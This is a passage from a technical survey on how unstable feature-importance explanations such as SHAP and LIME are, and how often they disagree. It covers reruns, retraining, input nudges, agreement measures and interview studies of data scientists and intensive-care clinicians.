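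The corrections rely on smooth functions, but the absolute value in the mean absolute score has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|u|$ by $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$, which is smooth at zero and almost equal to $|u|$ elsewhere. With $\beta=100$, a score of 0.05 stays at 0.05, while a score of 0.01 becomes 0.0076. As the dataset grows, $\beta$ has to grow fast enough to make the distortion vanish but slowly enough to keep the corrections working. For a feature that has no effect on anyone, the estimated variance tends to zero and the ordinary interval is unreliable. Setting a minimum for the variance solves this, but the intervals can then be wider than necessary.

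The theory excludes the case that opened this section. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that every mixture of two people's values that SHAP creates can occur in the population. If payment history and savings always agree, no one has only one of them, and the method gives no valid interval. The theory also requires that mixtures not be too much more common than the corresponding real people. For two jointly normal features, this condition as stated holds only if the correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. Many real datasets contain more strongly correlated features, and the test by Marx and colleagues used a correlation of 0.99.

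The experiments with this method use simulated data with five features, and they test a related procedure for learning the SHAP scores themselves rather than the intervals. With 20,000 data points, the corrected procedure had a mean squared error of 0.141, compared with 0.288 for an uncorrected one. Part of that gap arises because the corrected version used all the data for both of its steps, while the uncorrected one split the data in half. No experiment tests how often the confidence intervals contain the true global score in samples of realistic size.

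### RoSHAP

Global scores can be unstable when data are scarce. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell two types of leukaemia apart using 7,129 gene measurements from 72 patients. They divided the data into training and test sets in three different ways. The model classified every test case correctly each time, but the genes with the highest SHAP scores differed substantially. A laboratory that followed up the leading genes from one run might spend its money on the wrong ones.

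Their method resamples the data with replacement, refits the model and computes SHAP scores for the cases left out of that sample. For each feature, it adds up the absolute scores. After many rounds, each feature has a distribution of totals, which RoSHAP condenses into one number:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

$P_{0j}$ is the share of rounds in which the feature had no effect, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. The formula gives higher values to features whose totals are large, steady and rarely zero. The type of model and its settings stay fixed, so the distribution mainly reflects changes in the data.

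In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of which were informative, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12 after 1,000 rounds. It did as well after ten rounds, although the lowest-ranked of the ten was then 317th rather than 85th. SHAP scores from a single fit put five in the top 12 according to the paper's table, or four according to its text, and the most informative feature scored zero. That single fit may have been unusually bad, since the same feature had a nonzero total in all 1,000 resampled fits. On real data, where the informative features are unknown, Xiang and colleagues retrained models on the features that each method selected. Models trained on RoSHAP's selections generally predicted about as well as those trained on other methods' selections. On a dataset of molecules, the choice of method made little difference because many features were similarly important.

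Xiang and colleagues justify using few rounds by proving that the totals approximately follow a normal distribution. The proof assumes that the scores of different cases are independent. But all the scores within a round come from the same refitted model, so when that model happens to rely heavily on a feature, this affects the scores of many cases together. The proof also requires that no small group of cases dominate the total, and Xiang and colleagues say the leukaemia data don't meet this requirement.

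RoSHAP can rank a feature low because another feature duplicates it. Suppose a training procedure picks payment history in half the rounds and savings in the other half. Each scores 0.4 per person in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, so the median of its nonzero scores is 0.4 and the standard deviation of all its scores is 0.2. Each gets a RoSHAP score of 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.4. If the small loan scores about 0.2 in every round with a standard deviation of 0.02, its RoSHAP score is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, five times as much. A bank that kept only the top feature would drop both payment history and savings, although in every round one of them contributed twice as much as the small loan. The score distributions would show this, with two peaks each for payment history and savings, so a report should include them along with the ranking.

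### Models that need no explainer

A more radical response is to stop explaining complex models. Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of model class reliance, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader may not know where. For tabular data with meaningful features, at least, Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models predict less well. She argues from the Rashomon set that if a great many models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

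This argument is strong for an audit. A bank that uses $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$ can show the formula to the applicant, who can see that losing her good payment history would lower the model's output by 0.4. Nobody has to choose background data, a neighbourhood width or an explainer, and there is no sampling error.

Readable models also have equally good rivals. The formula $0.1+0.4S+0.2L$ is just as short and fits the bank's data just as well, so the 0.4 beside payment history describes the model the bank chose and may not be true of borrowers. In the simulation by Marx and colleagues, the refitted models whose intervals missed the true scores about half the time were linear models with only three features. Simplicity does make the rivals easier to study, because the frequentist guarantee requires a fairly simple class of models and an analyst is more likely to find the most extreme members of such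 a class.

The choice between the two formulas also affects people outside the training data. If someone has savings but no good payment history and wants a large loan, one formula predicts a repayment probability of 0.1 and the other predicts 0.5. To find out which prediction is more accurate, the bank would have to lend to some people like this and see how many repay.

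## Experiments that compute the same explanation again

Researchers can also measure the variation in scores directly by computing an explanation several times and comparing the results. Rerunning the explainer on the same model and input shows how much the scores vary because of its random draws. Changing the input slightly, for example by adding 1% to an applicant's income, shows whether people who are almost alike get similar scores. Retraining the model shows how much the scores depend on one particular training run. Scores can be stable under one of these changes but not another. Tree SHAP's scores, for example, are identical on every rerun but can change a lot after retraining.

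### Measuring how far apart two explanations are

In the loan example, background rows A and B gave payment history, savings and the small loan scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. Rows A and C gave 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores is the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$\sqrt{(0.10-0.30)^2+(0.30-0.10)^2+(0.20-0.20)^2}=0.283.$$

Users often see only the top-k features, the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. Top-k Jaccard distance compares two such lists and equals one minus their Jaccard index. With rows A and B, the top two features are savings and the small loan. With rows A and C, they are payment history and the small loan. The lists share one of three distinct features, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.667.

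Jaccard distance ignores the order within a list, but rank-biased overlap takes it into account. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of the first $\ell$ features that two rankings of $d$ features have in common. Hwang and colleagues compute the distance

$$1-(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell-p^{d},\qquad p=1-\frac1d.$$

Disagreement near the top of the rankings increases the distance most. With three features, swapping the first two gives a distance of 0.333, while swapping the last two gives 0.111. The small loan is second in both loan rankings, but the first and third features are swapped, which gives 0.444.

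These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the scores were 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 in one run and 0.19, 0.21 and 0.20 in the next. The Euclidean distance drops to 0.028, a tenth of what it was, but the other two distances stay at 0.667 and 0.444.

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices computed from repeated LIME runs on the same input. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If two runs each select two features and have one in common, the share is 50%. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the features' coefficients, which are LIME's importance scores. For each feature, the software computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in every run that selected the feature, then finds the share of interval pairs that overlap. The CSI is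 the average of these shares over all features.

A low CSI shows that the coefficients vary by more than their intervals allow for. The changes can be large even when the CSI is high, because using fewer perturbations makes the coefficients vary more but also widens the intervals. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, about 0.6% of pairs fail to overlap, whether each run uses 500 perturbations or 50,000.

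Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loan applications from Italian financial institutions. They trained boosted trees on 20 features and ran LIME ten times for one applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, keeping seven features each time. With suitable settings, both indices were high and the leading features made financial sense, but when the neighbourhood width and ridge penalty were badly chosen, each run gave a different explanation. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so the check is quick enough for anyone who uses LIME.

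### Five SHAP runs for every case

Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP in a much larger experiment. They used four datasets and five classes of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. They computed the scores for each test case five times, usually with 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They found similar patterns with KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP, which samples orders of features instead of coalitions.

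To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For rankings, they took one ranking and scrambled it twice under a Mallows model, in which each further pair of features out of order makes a ranking less likely by a factor $q$. They tried $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and used the lowest average distance as the reference level. For Euclidean distance, they imagined dividing a total score $T$ at random among the features, twice, with about a third of the features receiving 60% to 80% of the total on average. If feature $i$ receives an average share $m_i$, the typical distance between the two divisions is

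$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\kappa}\Bigl(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ keeps each division closer to the average. They set $T$ to 0.4 and again used the lowest value over a range of settings.

The table gives the results for FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP and randomly drawn background rows. The percentages are shares of all pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top-3 distance above reference | Different leading feature |
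|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Between 24% and 49% of the pairs exceeded the reference level for top-3 Jaccard distance. For Euclidean distance, the share rounded to zero on every dataset. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability and warn against relying on Euclidean distance alone.

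The contrast is partly due to the reference levels. Two top-3 lists that differ in one feature have a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which already exceeds the reference, so any change in the listed features counts. The Euclidean reference is much harder to exceed. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives at least 0.125, whereas scores from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full training data. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as plain frequencies. At least one of the top three features changed in a quarter to a half of the comparisons, although the scores moved little.

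The reference levels, which Hwang and colleagues describe as yardsticks, are not significance tests either. The researchers chose the levels' parameters partly to match the variation they had observed, and the ten pairs for each case are not independent because they come from only five runs.

### Retraining compared with new background rows

Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they chose new background rows. They gave each step its own random seed and changed one seed at a time. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more, though some models were exceptions. On the two large datasets, new background rows changed them more.

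This pattern is plausible because models trained on a few hundred rows can differ more than models trained on 36,000, but four datasets are too few to establish that dataset size is the cause. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an organisation with plenty of data can stabilise its charts most easily by using more background rows, while one with little data also needs to look at several models.

The explainer seed does not control all of the explainer's randomness. When KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of evaluating all of them, the seed does not fix which ones it samples, although it should, so the coalitions can change along with the background rows. This matters mainly for German Credit, because the limit of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of eight or ten features. On Diabetes, disagreement between runs rounded to zero once every run used the full training data as background.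 For the two neural networks on German Credit, 9% to 13% of the pairs still had different top-3 lists under most sampling methods. These differences must come from the coalitions, since every run used the same background rows.

Feature lists are likely to be less stable for models with many features. A further experiment used heart rhythm data with 278 features and limited the explainer to ten nonzero scores. The ten features from one run typically overlapped only partly with those from another (an average Jaccard index of about 0.35). The top-3 lists differed in 78% to 84% of the comparisons, and the leading feature differed in 34% to 38%.

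### Whether changes of rank matter

These changes may be harmless to someone relying on a single chart. If two features score 0.20 and 0.21, it hardly matters which comes first, and a feature that drops from third to fourth is still important. Results on two of the datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, largely support this view. Hwang and colleagues found that the leading feature differed in only about one pair in twenty, so most changes happened lower in the ranking. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing background rows, the top-2 lists differed in 14% of comparisons and the top-5 lists in 46%.

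On Give Me Some Credit, by contrast, the leading feature changed in 42.9% of the comparisons, and for 67.7% of the people in the test set the five runs did not agree on one leading feature. Near-ties for first place could explain this, but swaps between third and fourth place cannot. The average scores on this dataset are small, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that modest fluctuations are enough to reorder the features. Measuring the gap between neighbouring features within each explanation would settle the question, but they did not do this.

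The reply therefore works for a user who sees the scores' sizes and knows their sampling error, but not for one who sees only the order of the scores. A lender might tell each rejected applicant only the main reason, for example. Computing the explanation again would often give a different reason, and the applicant could not know that the two had been almost tied.

Some changes are also much too large to be near-ties. For one applicant in the German Credit data, the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and the five runs produced these scores:

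| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
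| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

The score for existing credits was 21 times as large in one run as in another, which moved the feature from eleventh place to second. An applicant who saw only the higher score might have paid off a loan for no good reason. This case is extreme. In the median case in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

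The model was confident about this applicant, but her explanation was still unstable. Explanations usually varied more for uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models' feature rankings changed more for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 than for those between 0.4 and 0.6. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset had serious payment problems, so confident predictions of low risk are common. If the importance scores for these predictions are small and close together, a small error can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this might be why the rankings changed more, but they have not tested this directly.

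### More rows, better rows and cluster centres

The direct way to reduce sampling variation is to use more background rows. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, going from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with different top-3 lists from 49% to 19%, but it required 16 times as many model runs.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, propose choosing the rows more carefully. Their method, compress then explain (CTE), uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to select a small set of real rows. For a wide class of smooth functions, the average over these rows closely matches the average over the full data. They prove that the error in SHAP's value function $v(T)$ is at most the mismatch between the two sets of rows times the largest output the model can give, so a small mismatch limits the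 error for every coalition at once. In their tests on more than 50 datasets, CTE often reached the same error as random sampling with a half to a third of the rows.

In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, CTE helped in some settings but not in others. With FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, it lowered the share of comparisons with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. The share rose from 4.4% to 4.9% on German Credit and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes. The two papers' results are compatible because an improvement equivalent to having two or three times as many rows makes the scores more accurate, but ranking nearly tied features consistently can require far greater accuracy.

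K-Means, a clustering method, gives very different results. It divides the training data into groups and uses the centre of each group as a background row, after rounding every feature to a value that occurs in the data. The runs agree closely, but their scores compare the prediction with these centres instead of the original training data. In the loan example, the centre of A, B, C and D is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which rounds to (0, 0, 0). With this one background row, SHAP gives all three features a score of 0.20 on every run. With all four people as background, the small loan scores 0.15 and ranks last.

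Hwang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each explanation with one that used the full training data as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the full-background scores ranged across models from 0.026 to 0.051 for K-Means, 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows and 0.006 to 0.009 for CTE. For the decision tree, the difference in the top-3 list exceeded the reference in 89% of the comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows and 16% with CTE.

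The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because its scores from the two backgrounds added up to the same prediction for each person. For some of the neural networks, the two sums differed, by as much as 0.216 with FT-Transformer, so something besides the background must have changed between the runs. In the tree's results, a developer who chose a sampling method by how well its runs agreed would pick the one whose explanations were furthest from the full-background scores.

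### Nudging the input

An early study of stability changed the input instead of rerunning the explainer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation meant to hold near an input should stay roughly the same for very similar inputs. They measured the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

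Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the nudge. If a nudge of 0.1 changes the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No value is ideal, so the measure can only compare explainers. The researchers used a search program to find the nudge that gives the largest ratio, with a limit of 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slower. Small nudges make little sense for categorical features, such as those in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, so the researchers compared each person with the most similar real people in the data.

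LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a neural network they often gave very different scores to neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, every explainer's output changed when the input was altered in ways that barely affected the classifier's output, and LIME's changed most. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, a change that people could hardly see moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked completely different. Overall, perturbation-based explainers were less stable than gradient-based ones.

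Two other effects can raise the ratio. First, LIME draws new perturbations on each run, so its scores change even without a nudge. If reruns alone move the scores by 0.02, a nudge of 0.001 gives a ratio of 20 even if the nudge itself has no effect. Second, the model's own output can jump. Suppose the bank records savings as 1 if an applicant has at least €5,000. One more euro can then raise the output from 0.3 to 0.7. With all four background people, the SHAP scores change from 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15 to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The ratio is very large even though the scores describe the model correctly.

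*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two nearby inputs, its exact SHAP scores change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of features and the distance is Euclidean. The theorem also covers models that exceed the limit $L$ on output changes for a small share of inputs. It suggests that comparing the change in the scores with the change in the model's output is a fairer test than the raw ratio.

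Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and concluded that it depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults wants to see that an image classifier reacts to background noise, even if the reaction differs from one image to the next. A scientist using a model to study the world wants only the features that the model relies on consistently. They argued that explanations for the scientist may need to be even more stable than the model.

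### Why stable scores can be wrong

Stability tests compare explanations only with one another, so they cannot detect an error that all the explanations share. For example, an explainer that gave every applicant 0.3 for payment history, 0.2 for savings and 0.1 for the small loan would pass every test described so far. Its scores would stay the same after a rerun, a small change to the input or retraining, but they would contain no information about the model.

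Stability and accuracy don't always go together in explainers in actual use either. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) applied LIME, SHAP and a third explainer to logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide a known answer for comparison. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but also the most accurate. Visani and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on LIME's stability that runs may agree with one another and still not match the model. In *OptiLIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and Chesani therefore looked for the most stable settings that still gave a relevant local explanation. They measured the linear explanation's fit using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces.

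Measuring faithfulness requires some standard of correctness. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, set out three principles for such a standard:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the measure should not always favour keeping the explanation the same.
- Model relativism: when the model changes, the measure should not always favour keeping the explanation the same.
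- On-manifold evaluation: changes in how the model treats unrealistic inputs should not affect the rating of an explanation for a realistic one.

The explainer with fixed scores shows why the first two are needed. The third targets tests that alter the supposedly important features and measure how much the output changes. Rawal and colleagues argue that such tests favour explainers that work the same way, since anyone could build an explainer to maximise the test's score.

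An alternative, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), rates explanations without running altered inputs through the model. For each case, it takes the $n$ features with the largest scores and finds the $k$ other cases in the data most similar on those features alone. It then guesses the model's prediction for the case from the model's predictions for these neighbours. The rating is the share of correct guesses over all cases, so an explanation does well if its top-ranked features are enough to recover the model's predictions.

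Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with two features and 20,000 points in four clouds, one in each corner of a square. The model gives 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise, so an explanation for a point in the top right corner should rank the first feature higher. If it does, the point's neighbours are points with similar values of that feature. They all get a prediction of 1, so AXE's guess is right and the rating is about 1.0. If the explanation ranks the second feature higher, the neighbours come from both the left and the right of the square, and the rating is about 0.5. A test that alters the top-ranked feature slightly cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1.

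Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models designed to mislead explainers. In 2019, Slack and colleagues described an attack in which a model uses a protected feature, such as race or gender, to make decisions about realistic people, but uses a harmless feature when it receives the artificial mixtures that SHAP or LIME creates. The explainer then scores the harmless feature highest. Rawal and colleagues recreated ten such models from data on credit and crime and wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a harmless one as the most important. For all ten models, AXE rated the correct explanation higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the incorrect one (0.680 to 0.765). A test that altered the most important feature failed for three models, and one that altered unimportant features failed for seven.

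Rerunning SHAP would not expose such a model, because the false scores come from how the model treats the artificial mixtures SHAP uses as inputs. SHAP is right in one sense, since it correctly describes the model's behaviour on those mixtures. Janzing and colleagues' argument for using such mixtures holds only if the model behaves sensibly on them, which these models were designed not to do.

AXE also has weaknesses. It ignores the signs of the scores and uses their sizes only to rank the features. It can also be coarse for a single case. For one diabetes prediction, it rated SHAP's explanation at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and plain gradients at 0.4, but these ratings are based on five neighbours, so a difference of 0.2 represents one person. The main weakness is that AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses the feature. If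 a harmless feature were a perfect copy of the protected one, explanations naming either would get the same rating.

This limits AXE when several models fit equally well. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) restate model relativism for this case as the requirement that explanations should differ when two models make similar predictions by different internal means. In the loan data where payment history and savings always match, $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$ and $0.1+0.4S+0.2L$ make identical predictions, so AXE gives any explanation the same rating for both. To tell the models apart, an analyst has to test an applicant with only one of the two advantages, but on-manifold evaluation rules out such artificial inputs.

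## Comparisons of methods, and how practitioners handle disagreement

A real model's predictions have no known correct explanation to check against, so many data scientists run several explainers and compare the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations, measured the conflicts on real data and asked practitioners which explanation they would rely on. All figures below come from the 2024 journal version, which differs from the 2022 preprint in some numbers.

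### What practitioners count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for three American technology and financial companies and used explainers such as LIME and SHAP every day. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one explainer on a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often encountered disagreement between them. The researchers recruited the interviewees through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the 84% may not hold for data scientists in general. In a later questionnaire, 14 of 19 people who used explainers (74%) reported disagreement in their daily work. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to it.

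Most interviewees relied on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, and 21 called it the most critical piece of information. Two explanations disagreed, according to 19 interviewees, if they gave a feature opposite signs. For 18, they disagreed if they ranked the top features in a different order, and for 16, if they reversed the order of two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee had seen one explainer count a bankruptcy towards a loan denial and another count it against the denial, and would trust the model's prediction only with the first explanation.

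All but one of the practitioners said that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number. Yet they expected the rankings to match. This is hard to justify, since what a ranking means depends on what its scores measure. For the loan applicant, SHAP scored all three features equally at 0.2, while replacing one feature at a time ranked the small loan last.

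Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose two explainers give these scores for the same prediction:

| Feature | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Loan size | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ranks depend on absolute scores, so loan size comes third for both explainers despite its opposite signs. With $k=3$ for the measures that use top-k features, the results are:

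| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-k features that are in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign and rank | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of chosen features in the same order | 5/6 |
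| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings of the chosen features | 0.8 |

Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Payment history and savings each move by one place, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

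The same two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another, so saying that explainers "disagree" means little without naming the measure. None of the six measures accounts for the gaps between importance scores, so a swap between two nearly tied features counts as much as any other swap.

### Six explainers on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. They increased the number of samples until the scores no longer changed significantly, or used far more samples than usual, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement they found.

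One neural network predicted the risk category of criminal defendants from seven features in the COMPAS data. For 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that the two explainers tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' distinction between slopes and slopes multiplied by the feature's value predicts this split.

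Sarpong and Commey argue that such conflicts are not evidence of a fault. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so disagreement between them is expected. Before interpreting a conflict, an analyst should check that both explainers refer to the same model output, divide the input into the same features and use the same value function. By this standard, the COMPAS results show that the choice of explainer matters a great deal, but they do not show that any of the six explainers miscalculates.

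The agreement figures also need a baseline. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71 for feature agreement but only 0.14 for rank agreement. They nevertheless treat anything below 0.75 on either measure as non-trivial disagreement. They report somewhat higher feature agreement than rank agreement, but the way the measures are calculated would by itself produce a gap in that direction.

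Explainers disagreed about as much over the neural network as over logistic regression, or more. They sometimes disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS. The researchers suggested that the larger number of features might be the reason, but they found no drastic change when they tested datasets with up to 128 features.

Disagreement was greater for text. The model classified sentences from news articles by topic, with each word as a feature. The explainers were compared on their top 11 words ($k = 11$), about a quarter of the average sentence. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists.

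The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of a photograph and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Because the explainers and the size of the features both changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the other.

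### How practitioners chose between explanations

In the final study, 25 people compared explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked in industry. Nearly half had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, with a different pair of explainers each time. According to the main text, the researchers picked cases with high disagreement. According to an appendix, they maximised the rank correlation, which would have favoured cases with high agreement. The appendix is probably wrong, because participants judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers.

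Whenever participants saw any disagreement between two explanations, they had to say which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Because 38% of all answers were "it depends", the 66.7% must be a share of only the pairs that included KernelSHAP. Industry participants chose SHAP more often than academics did (80% against 60%), but groups of 12 and 13 are too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

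Most of the stated reasons had nothing to do with the defendant or the model. In 33% of cases, participants preferred a method for its theory, its stability or the date of its paper. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. The main reasons for each of the four favourites were:

| Explainer chosen | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Better for tabular data (36%), more familiar (25%), better algorithm (14%) |
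| LIME | Better for tabular data (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| Integrated Gradients | Better paper (86%) |
| SmoothGrad | The scores shown (58%), newer or better paper (33%) |

A method's reputation is weak evidence that any one explanation is right. Many people use SHAP for tabular data, but that doesn't make its scores right for a particular defendant. SHAP's axioms don't guarantee this either, because they don't specify which comparison the scores should be based on.

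In a further 32% of cases, participants chose the chart that matched their intuition, for instance because it gave high scores to prior offences and time in jail. This reason at least concerns the case, but participants were judging the explanation against their beliefs about crime rather than against what the model does. If a model relies heavily on race, a faithful explanation has to show that, and someone who always picks the more plausible chart may discard the one that reveals the problem. One participant did notice that gradient times input gave importance only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

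The participant with the best answer refused to choose, saying that it depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline person or a description of the model's behaviour close to the input. Knowing which the user wants can settle the conflict.

Participants in the study had no way to test faithfulness. They saw scores without the defendant's feature values, which at least one of them asked for, and they could not run the model. The study therefore cannot show that practitioners would ignore better evidence if they had it. Participants' accounts of their own work are better evidence of how they handle disagreement. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreement in that work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve it, and two used or proposed a measure of faithfulness. The paper's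 statement that 86% of respondents relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Clinicians with two explanations of one alert

Doctors and nurses can check an alert against the patient's condition as well as the explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed participants a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind the warning.

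Each clinician considered two patients and saw explanations from two methods for each. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct in both cases.

The clinicians were not very concerned about the differences, as long as the alerts were accurate. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient. Three participants pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. But three others warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could leave them less certain.

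Like the data scientists, the clinicians favoured explanations that matched what they already thought. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust in an explanation to whether it did. One doctor preferred an explanation because it matched what they called "my ground truth".

Rahman and colleagues chose only correct predictions, so their finding does not cover false alarms. A doctor who must decide whether an alarm is false may depend much more on the explanation. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews about HIV care in which one clinician would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. If other clinicians do the same, they will mostly read explanations when they disagree with the model. The intensive care study did not test that situation with either of its two patients.

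Interviews are a good way to learn which differences people notice and what they want from an explanation. For example, six of the intensive care clinicians asked for information about certainty or possible bias in the prediction. But a sample of 14 people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot establish how common a view is, and answers about a desktop prototype may not match behaviour on a busy ward. People may also misjudge their own motives. Someone who picks SHAP out of habit, for instance, might cite its theory as the reason. The most important limitation is that interviews cannot determine which explanation was faithful to the model.

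### Are the top features necessary or sufficient?

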